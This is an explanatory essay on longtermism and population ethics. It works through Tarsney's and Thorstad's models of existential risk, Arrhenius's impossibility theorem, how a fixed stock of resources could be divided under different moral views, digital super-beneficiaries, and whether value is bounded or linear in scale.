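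Someone could also reject the premise that the date of a life makes no difference. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now would count for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today, and distant galaxies would hardly matter. Bostrom says his conclusion could survive some discounting, but the rate would have to be tiny. Utilitarians usually reject discounting because a toothache in the year 3000 will hurt as much as one now. A better reason to give the far future less weight is that we may be unable to affect it.

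### How later events could erase the benefit

Suppose a research grant prevents a pandemic that would have killed everyone, but a war kills everyone 2,000 years later. The grant saved 2,000 years of civilisation, which is a great achievement but far less than billions of years. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney builds a model around this possibility and asks whether our influence fades faster than the future grows. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do now depends mainly on how it could affect the very distant future.

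Tarsney compares two ways to spend a million dollars. Spending it on health programmes in poor countries would add about 10,000 years of healthy life. Spending it on preventing existential catastrophes would slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. To estimate the increase, he supposes that all of humanity, working on nothing else for a thousand years, could raise that chance by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, so it would raise the chance by 2 × 10^-14. He intends this as a very low estimate.

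Two kinds of event could later erase the benefit. A new catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the money saved. Or another civilisation might have arisen if humanity had died out, so that saving humanity made less difference than it seemed. If r is the expected number of such events per year, the chance that the benefit survives for t years is e^(−rt), which shrinks towards zero as t grows.

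If humanity stays on Earth and produces the same value v every year, the expected value of saving it is the sum of v·e^(−rt) over all future years, which is v/r. If it spreads in all directions at a steady speed, the settled region is a sphere, and the number of stars in it, and so the value produced each year, grows as t^3. The sum of t^3·e^(−rt) over all future years is 6/r^4.

Halving r doubles the average time before something erases the benefit. On Earth, where value is proportional to 1/r, this doubles the value. In space, where value is proportional to 1/r^4, civilisation lasts twice as long and reaches twice as far, which gives it eight times as many stars, so the value is sixteen times as high.

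Tarsney's full model also accounts for the value produced on Earth, the lower density of stars beyond the Milky Way and the eventual death of the stars. He assumes that settlers travel at a tenth of the speed of light and that 300 million people live around each star. The table shows the expected value of spending on survival as a multiple of the value of the health programmes.

| Erasing events per year (r) | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity expands |
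|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.12 | 1.5 billion |

The value of expansion rises by a factor of 10,000 between the first two rows, which matches fourth-power growth. It rises more slowly in later rows because the settlers have left the Milky Way for much emptier space.

With expansion, spending on survival is the better choice if r is below about 0.000135 a year (1.3% a century). A rate that low is plausible for a stable civilisation, though far from certain. Without expansion, r has to be below about 1 in 80 million a year. Tarsney thinks the chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth might alone be higher than that.

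On these numbers, the case for putting survival first depends heavily on expansion, but they are deliberately harsh. If a million dollars could improve humanity's chances of survival by one in ten billion, and the solar system eventually produced a hundred times as much value as Earth does now, spending on survival would be the better choice even without interstellar travel, as long as r stayed below 0.6% a year. People who doubt that anyone will ever reach another star may still have good reason to worry about extinction, but no reason to think the stakes are as large as Bostrom says.

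### Should tiny probabilities decide?

We don't know r, or whether humanity will expand, so Tarsney assigns probabilities to both. Suppose there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity expands and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance that r is as low as one in a million a year. The expected value of spending on survival is still about 47 times that of the health programmes. Adding a one in a million chance that settlers surround their stars with computers full of happy minds raises the ratio to more than 100 billion.

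These numbers are expected values, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Almost all of the 47 comes from the case in which humanity expands and r is very low. The chance that this happens and that the money makes the difference is one in a million times 2 × 10^-14, or 2 × 10^-20. A million dollars given on these terms would almost certainly achieve nothing, while the same money could have prevented about 330 deaths.

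Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for letting tiny chances of enormous payoffs decide what to do. An unarmed thief could exploit a fanatic by promising to come back tomorrow and create 10^40 happy lives in exchange for the fanatic's wallet. The promise is almost certainly a lie, but unless the fanatic is extraordinarily sure of that, handing over the wallet has huge expected value. If the fanatic is that sure, the thief can always promise more lives.

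The natural remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but this creates a problem when many people act together. Tarsney's figure of 2 × 10^-14 is one donor's share of an effort by all of humanity that would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. If every donor ignored their share as too small to matter, nobody would contribute and the whole percentage point would be lost, so having only a small influence is a poor reason to do nothing.

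This reply doesn't help with the other improbable assumptions. If humanity is never going to expand, more donors won't change that, and they will all have relied on the same improbable assumption. How worrying this is depends on how improbable the assumptions are. The 1 in 1,000 figures are Tarsney's lower bounds, and he allows that expansion, a low r and star-powered computers might each be more likely than not. One of his anonymous reviewers suggested that the probability of very fast settlement or star-powered computers could be as low as 10^-1000. Tarsney reasonably calls that overconfident, since both seem consistent with known physics.

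Uncertainty about ethics raises a similar problem. Someone who gives the total view a 1% chance of being right could multiply its enormous stakes by 1% and conclude that it should govern their choices anyway. Tarsney mentions this extension of the argument, but philosophers disagree about whether moral theories can be weighed like bets. It would take much less to persuade me that a 1% chance of extinction deserves attention than that a 1% chance that the total view is true settles what everyone should do.

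### Thorstad's objections to the arithmetic

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts the total view for the sake of argument but disputes the numbers. He starts with Bostrom's 2013 claim that if Earth could support 10^16 more lives over the next billion years, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. That reduction is larger than it sounds, because humanity would have to survive all ten million centuries of that period for all those lives to be lived. To have even a one in 100 million chance of doing so, it would need to reduce the risk to about two in a million per century. Many researchers who worry about extinction put the risk this century at 15 to 20%.

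People today can reduce the risk in this century much more easily than the risk in distant ones. Thorstad shows that if the risk is r in every century, lowering it by f in this century alone adds f/r centuries to humanity's expected future. At a constant risk of 20%, a reduction of one percentage point is worth five years. In Bostrom's calculation, the same reduction was worth 10 million years.

Five more years for everyone on Earth is still a great deal, but it has to be weighed against other ways of helping people. Thorstad applies the point to a well-known estimate by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending 250 billion dollars to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by a hundredth of its current level. Their most favourable model gave a cost of between 13 cents and 5 dollars per year of life saved. If the total risk from all sources is 20% a century, and the money reduces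 biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to between 250 and 1,000 dollars, compared with about 100 dollars for good health programmes. If the total risk is 1% a century, the cost is between 13 and 50 dollars, which makes biosecurity cheaper than health programmes on that model, though not on the two less favourable ones.

Oddly, then, surviving this century is worth less the more dangerous later centuries are. Someone who warns that humanity faces a 20% risk in this century and every later one has a weaker case for reducing this century's risk than an optimist has.

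The best reply is that we don't know the risk will stay high. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it drops to almost nothing after this century and civilisation then lasts a billion years. One percentage point of safety now would be worth 10 million years in that case, so it is worth at least a million years in expectation, even if the other 90% is as bleak as Thorstad's example. The figure falls to around five years only if we are almost certain that humanity will never become safe. Thorstad mentions the hypothesis that we live in an unusually dangerous period but mostly sets it aside here, and I think it is the main point of disagreement. Tarsney notes that most of the dangers that worry people now were unimaginable a hundred years ago, and that living on many planets protects against asteroids better than against engineered diseases or hostile machines. These points give some reason for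 pessimism, but they don't justify near certainty that humanity will never become safe.

Thorstad also doubts that there will be so many people to save. Bostrom and Newberry estimate how many people the available resources could support and assume that about that many will exist. But people in rich countries today could support far larger families and choose not to. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, in which the world settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. Groups with large families might eventually reverse the decline, but he points out that their birth rates are falling too, and that children often don't share their parents' wish for a large family.

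Thorstad makes a similar change to Tarsney's model of expansion. Settlers who have just arrived on an empty planet have little reason to leave, so he gives each colony a thousand years to fill up before it sends people five light years further on. The frontier then moves at half a percent of light speed, and r has to be below about 0.0000145 a year for spending on survival to be the better choice. That is roughly a tenth of the earlier limit, even though the settlers reach only one eight-thousandth as many stars in any given time. The limit falls so little because r is raised to the fourth power, so a tenfold drop in r makes up for a ten-thousandfold loss of stars.

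Birth rates projected over many centuries are hard to trust, and Thorstad leaves digital minds out of his population estimates. Self-copying probes would spread even if no planet were crowded, and a program that someone can duplicate in seconds has no birth rate in the ordinary sense. Still, Thorstad is right that being able to support more people doesn't mean anyone will create them. A civilisation with a galaxy's resources might prefer to use them to make a small population extremely well off. By Bostrom's count of lives, that would be an enormous waste, even if each of those people had a far better life than anyone has had so far.

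## Many lives or better lives: dividing a fixed stock of resources

A civilisation that settled every galaxy it could reach would still have to choose between creating more people and giving each of them more resources. Let R be its fixed stock of matter and energy, and let c(w) be the amount needed to give one person a life at welfare w, where a life at zero is neither good nor bad for the person living it. If everyone has the same welfare, the stock supports n = R ÷ c(w) lives, and the civilisation has to choose w.

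The best choice depends partly on engineering, which determines c(w), and partly on what makes one population better than another. To compare the moral views, suppose that c(w) = 1 + w². The 1 represents the resources needed to keep a person alive. The w² means that each improvement requires more resources than the last, so raising a life from 0 to 1 takes one unit, while raising it from 9 to 10 takes 19. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, think it plausible that the resources required rise faster than welfare, but nobody knows the true curve. The units are also arbitrary. In one of their illustrations, a welfare of 2 stands for a very good but normal human life, and on that scale a life at 1 would be decent but unremarkable.

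### Five views, one budget

On the total view, the value of n lives at welfare w is nw, which here equals Rw ÷ (1 + w²). This is highest at w = 1, with R/2 lives. At lower welfare, too much of the resources goes to keeping people alive, and at higher welfare, too much goes to resource-intensive improvements.

On the critical-level view, the value a life adds is its welfare minus a fixed level k, so n lives at welfare w have a total value of n(w − k). If k is 1, the best choice is w = 1 + √2, or about 2.41. Each life then uses about 6.8 units of resources, so a stock of R units supports about R/6.8 lives.

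The average view ranks populations by average welfare alone. If nobody else exists, the planner should give the whole stock to one person.

Variable-value views are a compromise between the total and average views. They calculate value as average welfare multiplied by g(n), which rises with the number of people, n, but never passes a ceiling, M. Extra people therefore matter a lot in a small population and hardly at all in a large one. A simple choice is g(n) = nM ÷ (n + M).

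Person-affecting views do not share a single formula. On the strict version, the planner has no reason to create anyone and should spend the budget on people who already exist.

The table shows what each view recommends if R is a trillion and M is 10 billion. The last row also assumes that 10 billion people already exist.

| View | Value of n lives at welfare w | Welfare per life | Number of lives |
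|---|---|---|---|
| Total | nw | 1 | 500 billion |
| Critical-level (k = 1) | n(w − 1) | 2.41 | 146 billion |
| Variable-value | w × nM ÷ (n + M) | 10.05 | 9.8 billion |
| Average | w | about 1 million | 1 |
| Strict person-affecting | welfare of existing people only | 9.95 | 10 billion, none of them new |

A planner undecided between the total and critical-level views has some reason to favour quality. The division that is best on the total view has no value on the critical-level view, because everyone is exactly at the critical level. The division that is best on the critical-level view still achieves about 71% of the maximum on the total view. A compromise at w = 2 does better still, achieving 80% of the maximum on the total view and 97% on the critical-level view.

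This depends on where the critical level is, and nobody has a good way to choose it. If k is 3, the critical-level planner wants lives at about 6.2, which achieve only 32% of the maximum value on the total view. The total view's ideal is then a catastrophe on the critical-level view, because each of its 500 billion people makes the world worse, even though their lives are good for them.

### When a planner would face the Repugnant Conclusion

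The best-known objection to the total view is that it implies what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, the view implies that some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Ten billion people at welfare 100 have a total welfare of one trillion, and so do 100 trillion people at 0.01, so adding a few more people at 0.01 makes the larger population better. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, borrows Parfit's example of a life barely worth living, which consists of working on an assembly line, eating potatoes and listening to Muzak. Such a life could also be one whose ecstasies only just outweigh its agonies.

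Parfit's comparison leaves out the resources each population would need. A planner with a fixed stock would have to choose the potatoes and Muzak only if barely good lives used the fewest resources per unit of welfare, meaning that c(w) ÷ w was lowest when w was close to zero. In the example, it is lower at a welfare level of 1. A stock of about 100 trillion units could support either ten billion people at 100 or 100 trillion at 0.01, with the same total welfare. But it could also support 50 trillion people at 1, with fifty times the total. Barely good lives produce little welfare for the resources they use because nearly all of those resources go on upkeep.

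If upkeep took 10,000 times fewer resources and improvements took as many as before, the best choice on the total view would drop to w = 0.01. The planner would then actually face the Repugnant Conclusion. If welfare instead rose faster than resource use without limit, one gigantic mind would be best on the total view, as it is on the average view.

This needn't reassure a critic of the total view. Parfit objects to the ranking itself, whether or not anyone ever has to act on it. But someone planning a settlement should know how the resources a life requires vary with its quality before deciding that the total view leads to a universe of drab lives.

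### Arrhenius's theorem

The Repugnant Conclusion is hard to avoid because it follows from a very modest assumption, that a small drop in everyone's welfare is acceptable if enough extra people exist at the slightly lower level. *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* contains a short proof. It starts with ten billion people at level 100. Some larger population at 99 is at least as good, some still larger one at 98 is at least as good as that, and so on down to level 2. The same number of people at level 3 would be better than at level 2, so a huge population at 3 is better than the original ten billion. If a life at 3 is barely worth living, this is the Repugnant Conclusion.

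The total view also implies that any number of people in agony, together with enough people whose lives are barely good, would be better than a population in which everyone flourishes. Arrhenius (2011) calls this the Very Repugnant Conclusion in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*. He points out that someone could accept Parfit's conclusion and still reject this one, perhaps because they think suffering deserves more weight than happiness.

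He then proves that no ranking of populations can satisfy all of the following conditions:

1. **Egalitarian Dominance.** Of two populations of the same size, one is better if its members are all equally well off and better off than everyone in the other.
2. **General Non-Extreme Priority.** Giving enough people excellent lives in place of barely good ones is at least as good as giving one other person a slight benefit.
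3. **Non-Elitism.** Making the best-off person slightly worse off is acceptable if it raises enough worse-off people to that same slightly lower level.
4. **Weak Non-Sadism.** For some number of bad lives at some level, adding any number of good lives is at least as good as adding those bad ones.
5. **Weak Quality Addition.** Whoever else exists, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives plus any number of barely good ones.

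Each condition requires very little, and each of the views above violates at least one. The total view violates Weak Quality Addition. Critical-level views violate Weak Non-Sadism, because every good life below the critical level counts as a small loss, and enough small losses outweigh any fixed number of terrible lives. Strict person-affecting views violate Egalitarian Dominance when the two populations consist of different people, because then nobody is worse off in either.

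Average and variable-value views also break Weak Non-Sadism. Arrhenius shows this using a formula from the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, in which each extra person has, say, 90% of the weight of the one before. Suppose there is one person at welfare 100. Adding two people at +1 gives a value of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives about 94. Under this formula, it would be better to create the person with the bad life, because that lowers the average less.

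The philosopher Theodore Sider found a variable-value rule that avoids this problem by giving the most weight to the best-off people, but it violates Non-Elitism. Suppose each person has half the weight of the person ranked just above them. Two people with welfare 100 each then have a value of 150. Raising one to 110 and lowering the other to 81 gives 150.5, so the rule favours a change that makes the pair less equal and worse off in total.

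The theorem covers only views on which a series of small steps leads from an excellent life down to a barely good one. Some philosophers deny that such a series exists and hold that no amount of barely good life can equal even one excellent life. A planner who accepted that and maximised expected value would give up a trillion pleasant lives for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a single extra excellent one, which is little better than Parfit's problem.

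Population ethicists have become less determined to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. In *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (2021), Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 29 researchers in all, agree that a view can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion, and that avoiding it should no longer be the field's central goal. Some of them accept the conclusion, some are unsure, and others think it makes no sense. Their agreement fits Arrhenius's result well, though it isn't an argument for the total view. If every view has some hard-to-believe implication, philosophers have to weigh the implications against one another, without treating this one as automatically decisive.

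### Lives that exist whatever the planner does

So far, the calculations for the average view have assumed that the planner's people are the only ones. But many animals and people have already lived, and others may live on distant planets. These others can completely change which option is best on the average view. They make no difference to the choice on the total and critical-level views, because they add the same amount to every option.

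Suppose N lives exist whatever happens, with average welfare b, and the planner adds n lives with average welfare w. The new average is (Nb + nw) ÷ (N + n), so the planner changes the average by

(Nb + nw) ÷ (N + n) − b = n(w − b) ÷ (N + n).

If N is far larger than any n the planner might choose, the denominator is practically N for every option and can't affect the ranking. The options are then ranked by n(w − b), the formula for a critical-level view whose critical level is the average welfare of everyone else. Tarsney and Thomas prove this and show that variable-value views give the same ranking in this case. When the background population is huge, g is already close to its ceiling, so extra people matter only through their effect on the average.

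The background population is large. If we count only mammals, and assume that 100 billion have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out, with an average lifespan of ten years, about 6.6 × 10^17 have lived. Counting all vertebrates over 500 million years gives about 5 × 10^20. Even when Tarsney and Thomas treat every non-human mammal as a mouse and give it less weight for its small brain and short life, the total is equivalent to more than 10^13 humans.

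In one example, ten billion people are alive now at welfare 1, and 10^17 people at welfare 2 will follow if humanity survives. With no background population, the average view makes securing that future about twice as valuable as raising everyone now alive to welfare 1.5. With 10^13 background lives at welfare 0, securing it is about 4,000 times as valuable, and with 10^20 it is about 40 million times as valuable, the same ratio as on the critical-level view. So an average utilitarian who counts past animals has a strong reason to prevent extinction.

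Expansion is a harder case, because the future population could be much larger than the background. In the budget example, with background lives at zero, the average-view planner should choose w = √(1 + R/N). If N is a hundred times R, w is 1.005, almost the same as on the total view. If R is a million times N, w is about 1,000, and the planner should create only about N people. Newberry estimated that the reachable universe could support 10^45 biological lives, far more than the number of vertebrates that have ever lived on Earth. Past animals therefore give an average utilitarian a reason to care whether humanity survives, but no reason to fill billions of galaxies with people.

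Only a vast population elsewhere in the universe could do that. Tarsney and Thomas think one may well exist, since the universe is probably much larger than the part we can observe. If the universe contains infinitely many lives and our choices affect only finitely many, they suggest the average view should match a critical-level view exactly.

But then the planner needs to know how well those distant creatures' lives are going. If most are small animals with brief lives, b is probably close to zero and may be slightly negative. If it is negative, creating people whose lives are bad, but a little less bad than average, counts as an improvement. If most belong to flourishing civilisations, creating people who are very happy by human standards could make the universe worse. Tarsney and Thomas imagine total utilitarians in the Andromeda galaxy breeding quintillions of small animals with bland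 lives and sending proof to average utilitarians in the Milky Way. With enough such animals, the average utilitarians would act like total utilitarians.

An average utilitarian could avoid all this by counting only the people who might exist in the future that her choices affect. But then people who share this theory can end up working against each other. In an example from Tarsney and Thomas, one planner must create either a person at 0 who will be gone before her successor acts, or a person at −1 who will live alongside the people he creates. The successor can then create three people at 5 or one at 6. He would ignore the person at 0 and create the one at 6, for an average of 3 by the first planner's count. He would count the person at −1 and so create the three at 5, for an average of 3.5. The first planner therefore creates the person with the bad life, though both planners would have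 preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, which averages 3.75 by her count.

### Minds that need less

Digital minds could get many orders of magnitude more wellbeing from the same resources. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) call a being a super-beneficiary if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. The idea goes back to Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains so much from everything it consumes that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone else to it. Shulman and Bostrom assume that suitably designed machines can be conscious, and on that assumption they think there are many ways to build super-beneficiaries.

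Digital minds could need fewer resources than human minds. Software needs no food, housing or medicine, and anyone with enough hardware can copy it in moments. In one illustration, the energy that sustains a human for a month would sustain ten digital minds for a year, providing 120 times as many months of life.

Other methods would reduce the resources needed to make a life good. Designers could create minds without the hunger, boredom and habituation that limit human pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom also argue that evolution probably made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or mating improves those chances nearly as much per second. A designed mind might feel pleasure as intense as the worst human pain. On the preference account of welfare, it could want things that are trivially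 easy to provide, such as the existence of at least fourteen stars. On the objective-list account, it might sustain deeper friendships or complete more elaborate projects than any human.

In the budget example, if upkeep becomes 10,000 times cheaper, the best outcome on the total view is 5,000R lives at welfare 0.01. If improvements become 10,000 times cheaper instead, the best outcome is R/2 lives at welfare 100. Total welfare rises a hundredfold in both cases. Whether digital minds make the Repugnant Conclusion a practical problem therefore depends on which cost falls further.

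*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* raises a related complaint, that Shulman and Bostrom seem not to distinguish one mind that outweighs a human from a crowd of minds that do so collectively. The distinction may not matter much on the total view. An average utilitarian has good reason to want the single superhuman mind, but easy copying raises average welfare only if the copies live better than everyone else does on average.

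The best size for a mind is uncertain too. If welfare grows more slowly than resource use as minds get bigger, vast numbers of tiny minds would produce the most welfare. If it grows faster, a few giant minds would. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were ideal, especially since much of the human brain does jobs, such as processing sharp images, that seem to add little to awareness. Each tiny mind might be blissful on its own small scale, rather than miserable or bored, and it isn't obvious that a universe of them would be repugnant.

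A strict person-affecting view gives no reason to create super-beneficiaries, and it gives a reason not to create them if they would take resources from people already alive. Once they existed, though, their interests would count like anyone else's. Shulman and Bostrom note that a simple utilitarian would then have to give them everything and let humanity die out if humans were no longer useful.

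"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" favors settling the division in advance. If super-beneficiaries, digital minds that gain far more well-being from resources than humans do, got 99.99% of resources and humans got 0.01%, a total utilitarian would lose about a ten-thousandth of the achievable value. Humans might still get more than 90% of what they could want, because their share would be far more wealth than exists today. The arrangement would be hard to maintain when the digital minds vastly outnumber humans and think much faster.

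### Long lives, short lives and copies

A planner also has to decide how long each life should be. Suppose the stock supports a trillion years of life, and each year contains one unit of welfare. On the total view, ten billion lives of 100 years are worth as much as 100 million lives of 10,000 years. A critical level of 50 per lifetime favors the longer lives, because the shorter ones are then worth 50 each, or 500 billion altogether, and the longer ones 9,950 each, or 995 billion. On the average view, one person should live for the full trillion years.

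These preferences for long lives disappear if what matters is each stage of a life rather than the whole. Tarsney and Thomas mention this view as a reason someone might count people in proportion to their lifespan. The view is easier to accept for extremely long lives, because someone who remembers nothing of what she did 100,000 years ago may be no more closely connected to that earlier self than to a distant ancestor.

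The economics of software might favour very short lives. Shulman and Bostrom describe minds that begin as mature adults, could live for a very long time, and face deletion as soon as a better version appears. On the experience account, nothing is lost if happy replacements keep coming. But if it is bad for someone to die young when they could have gone on living, the planner inflicts that loss with each replacement. If death is bad in itself, frequent replacement also means more deaths per year lived. Arrhenius notes that a life of a few happy days might count as worth living on a hedonist view but not on an objective-list view. A mind that exists for an afternoon can enjoy itself, but it can't raise a child or sustain a long friendship.

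Copying also raises the question of whether a second, identical mind adds any value. The formulas in this section depend only on the number of people at each level of welfare, so a million copies of one contented person are worth as much as a million different, equally contented people. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original.

Most people would think it much worse to torture a million identical minds than to torture one, even if each went through exactly the same thing. If each copy's suffering counts separately, it is hard to see why its happiness shouldn't. In practice, most copies would soon stop being identical because they would have different experiences.

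Someone can accept this and still want variety. A thousand different novels seem better than a thousand copies of the best one, and a universe of different lives may be better in a similar way. Variety would then have value beyond the welfare in each life, which a strict welfarist would reject. But even a welfarist has a practical reason to avoid filling the universe with one design. If the designers have misunderstood what makes a life good, every copy will contain the same mistake.

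In the budget example, this insurance sacrifices fairly little welfare. Lives at levels between 0.5 and 2 produce at least 80% as much welfare per unit of resource as lives at the ideal level of 1, so a planner on the total view could allow that whole range and lose at most a fifth of the achievable value. If variety is also valuable in itself, so that each new copy adds less than the last, a second galaxy full of the same people would be worth less than the first.

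## Does value keep growing with scale?

Most arguments for expansion assume that a second galaxy full of the same people is worth as much as the first. Bostrom treated value as adding up across stars, so that a civilisation with half the stars would achieve half as much. This is a linear view, on which twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. On a bounded view, value has an upper limit, and a civilisation might come close to it without leaving the Milky Way.

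In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), of the research group Forethought, conclude that humanity would probably miss most of the achievable value if it survived and grew rich but nobody made a special effort to bring about the best outcome. They think this is true even on most bounded views.

### From extinction to the best feasible future

Moorhouse and MacAskill give near-term extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, so that they can say one future is twice as good as another. "Best feasible" means at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of the ways things could go, as a well-informed observer would estimate them.

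They value every other future by comparing getting it for certain with a lottery that gives the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. The future's value is the p at which the two are equally good. A future with a value of 0.3 is as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. They call anything above 0.5 a "mostly-great future" and anything above 0.9 a "eutopia". The method works only for moral views on which any two prospects can be compared, so someone who thinks some futures are incomparable can't use it.

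Their test case is a future they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it, and all are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and digital minds suffer very little.

Most people would probably call that a mostly-great future. But anyone who values it below 0.6 must prefer to it a gamble with a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance that everyone dies. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this preference seems wrong at first. They call a moral view "easygoing" if many likely futures count as mostly great under it, and "fussy" if hardly any do (less than 1%, say).

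### What a linear view demands

On a linear view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are reachable. Having that society for certain would be no better than a 1 in 20 billion chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise. Common-sense utopia would do far worse, because it needs at most one of the roughly 10^22 reachable stars.

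Filling every galaxy wouldn't be enough either, because the settlers could use them badly. If value adds up across separate pieces of matter, some arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit, and the best future repeats that arrangement as often as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that this arrangement might be as large as a planet with a history spanning epochs, or as small as a simple moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. A civilisation that used every star but got only a thousandth of the possible value from each would achieve a thousandth of the best future's value, however happy its people were.

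This matters only if the best uses are much better than other good ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill think they are, because they expect value per unit of resource to have a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few cases are far higher than the rest. Wealth and scientific citations are distributed this way, and so, apparently, is the good that health programmes do per dollar.

There is little direct evidence, and some of it is testimony. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the seconds before an epileptic seizure. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that either man would have made the trade. They also cite a survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

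Taken literally, that would make the peaks of human experience about as uneven as city sizes, since a country's largest city is often twice as big as its second largest. But people have no unit for intensity, and 2 is the first whole number above 1, so some respondents may have meant only "clearly more". An experience that is twice as intense also isn't necessarily twice as valuable. Human brains all need roughly the same amount of food, so a survey of people can't show how much value other kinds of mind would get from a kilogram of matter.

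Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that uncertainty is enough for their argument. Suppose you think there is a 90% chance that the best use of a star is hardly better than an ordinary good one, and a 10% chance that it is a thousand times better. Its expected value is then about a hundred times that of an ordinary good use, which is a good reason to find out what the best use is. But you would still think it 90% likely that an ordinary flourishing galaxy was close to the best that galaxy could be, so uncertainty alone doesn't show that most good futures fall far short of the best possible.

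### What difference a ceiling makes

The obvious way to avoid these demands is to put a ceiling on value, but whether that helps depends on what the ceiling applies to. Let x be the number of stars humanity uses well, with common-sense utopia counted as x = 1. The table compares four simple formulas for value, each scaled so that using all 10^22 stars well has a value of 1.

| How value grows with x | One star | An average galaxy | All reachable stars |
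|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: x | 10^-22 | 1 in 20 billion | 1 |
| Logarithmic: ln(1 + x) | 0.014 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Ceiling on humanity's own contribution: x ÷ (1 + x) | 0.5 | almost 1 | 1 |
| The same ceiling on the whole universe, with 10^30 well-used stars elsewhere | 10^-22 | 1 in 20 billion | 1 |

The linear row and the whole-universe row are practically the same because, as Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, a short enough piece of any smooth curve is almost straight. If there are vast numbers of other civilisations, everything humanity could do would move the universe's total value only a tiny distance along the curve, so doubling the resources would almost exactly double the difference they make. Similarly, a huge background population makes the average view behave like a critical-level view.

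The result holds only if a great deal of value exists elsewhere. If Earth has the only life in the universe, an upper limit on the universe's value also limits what humanity can contribute. If there are infinitely many good lives elsewhere, the universe's value has already reached that limit and nothing humanity does can increase it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill rather quickly dismiss views on which value grows without limit but more and more slowly. They consider such views less plausible than bounded ones, and fussier. But such views can still be fairly easygoing, since on the logarithmic formula one well-run galaxy is already a mostly-great future. Such views do have other problems, because they would still favour some very risky gambles for enormous gains and they become nearly linear if value elsewhere is counted.

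To be easygoing, a bounded view must therefore cap the value of the difference humanity makes, regardless of what happens elsewhere. The cap must also be low enough to approach with the resources humanity can reach, or value will again be nearly linear in those resources.

Caring about the difference you make can lead to strange choices. Suppose distant aliens have created either 10 units of value or none, with equal probability. Plan A adds 10 units in either case, for a total of 20 or 10. Plan B adds 21 units if the aliens created none and nothing if they created 10, for a total of 21 or 10. Both plans give the universe an even chance of 10, but plan B's other possible total is higher, so plan B is better. Yet if the value of humanity's own contribution has a low enough ceiling, adding 10 for certain is worth more than an even chance of adding 21, and someone who cares about their own contribution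 would choose plan A. Decision theorists say that such a view violates stochastic dominance.

### Counting the bad with the good

Real futures will contain some misery, so a bounded view needs a rule for counting it. One option is to count good and bad separately, with a ceiling on the total good and a similar limit on the total bad, and then add the results. Another is to count them jointly, by subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit.

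Suppose a miserable star system is as bad as a happy one is good. One future has ten happy systems and one miserable one, and a smaller future has just five happy ones. Using the formula from the table, the larger future is worth 10/11 − 1/2, or 0.41, under separate counting, and the smaller one is worth 5/6, or 0.83. Under joint counting, the larger future has a net total of nine happy systems and is worth 0.9, which is more than the smaller future's unchanged 0.83.

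Moorhouse and MacAskill find separate counting more natural, but it makes even tiny amounts of misery matter. If humanity fills all 10^22 stars and one part in 10^22 of what it creates is bad, the good is worth almost exactly 1. The bad adds up to one star system, which is worth −0.5, so the future just fails to be mostly great. In *Better Futures*, the collected edition of the series that includes the essay, MacAskill (2025) compares this to the present world, with its 400 trillion dollars of wealth, spending less than a ten-millionth of a cent on bad things. The division gives four millionths of a cent, but the difference does not affect the argument.

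It is hard to fix this by giving misery less weight. Common-sense utopia can score halfway up the value scale only if the first happy star system counts for a lot, and it would be odd if the first miserable one counted for almost nothing. Many people would give misery more weight than happiness, and Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that the badness of a future has no limit at all, because making a dystopia much larger could always make it twice as bad. Giving misery more weight and removing the limit on badness both make the view fussier.

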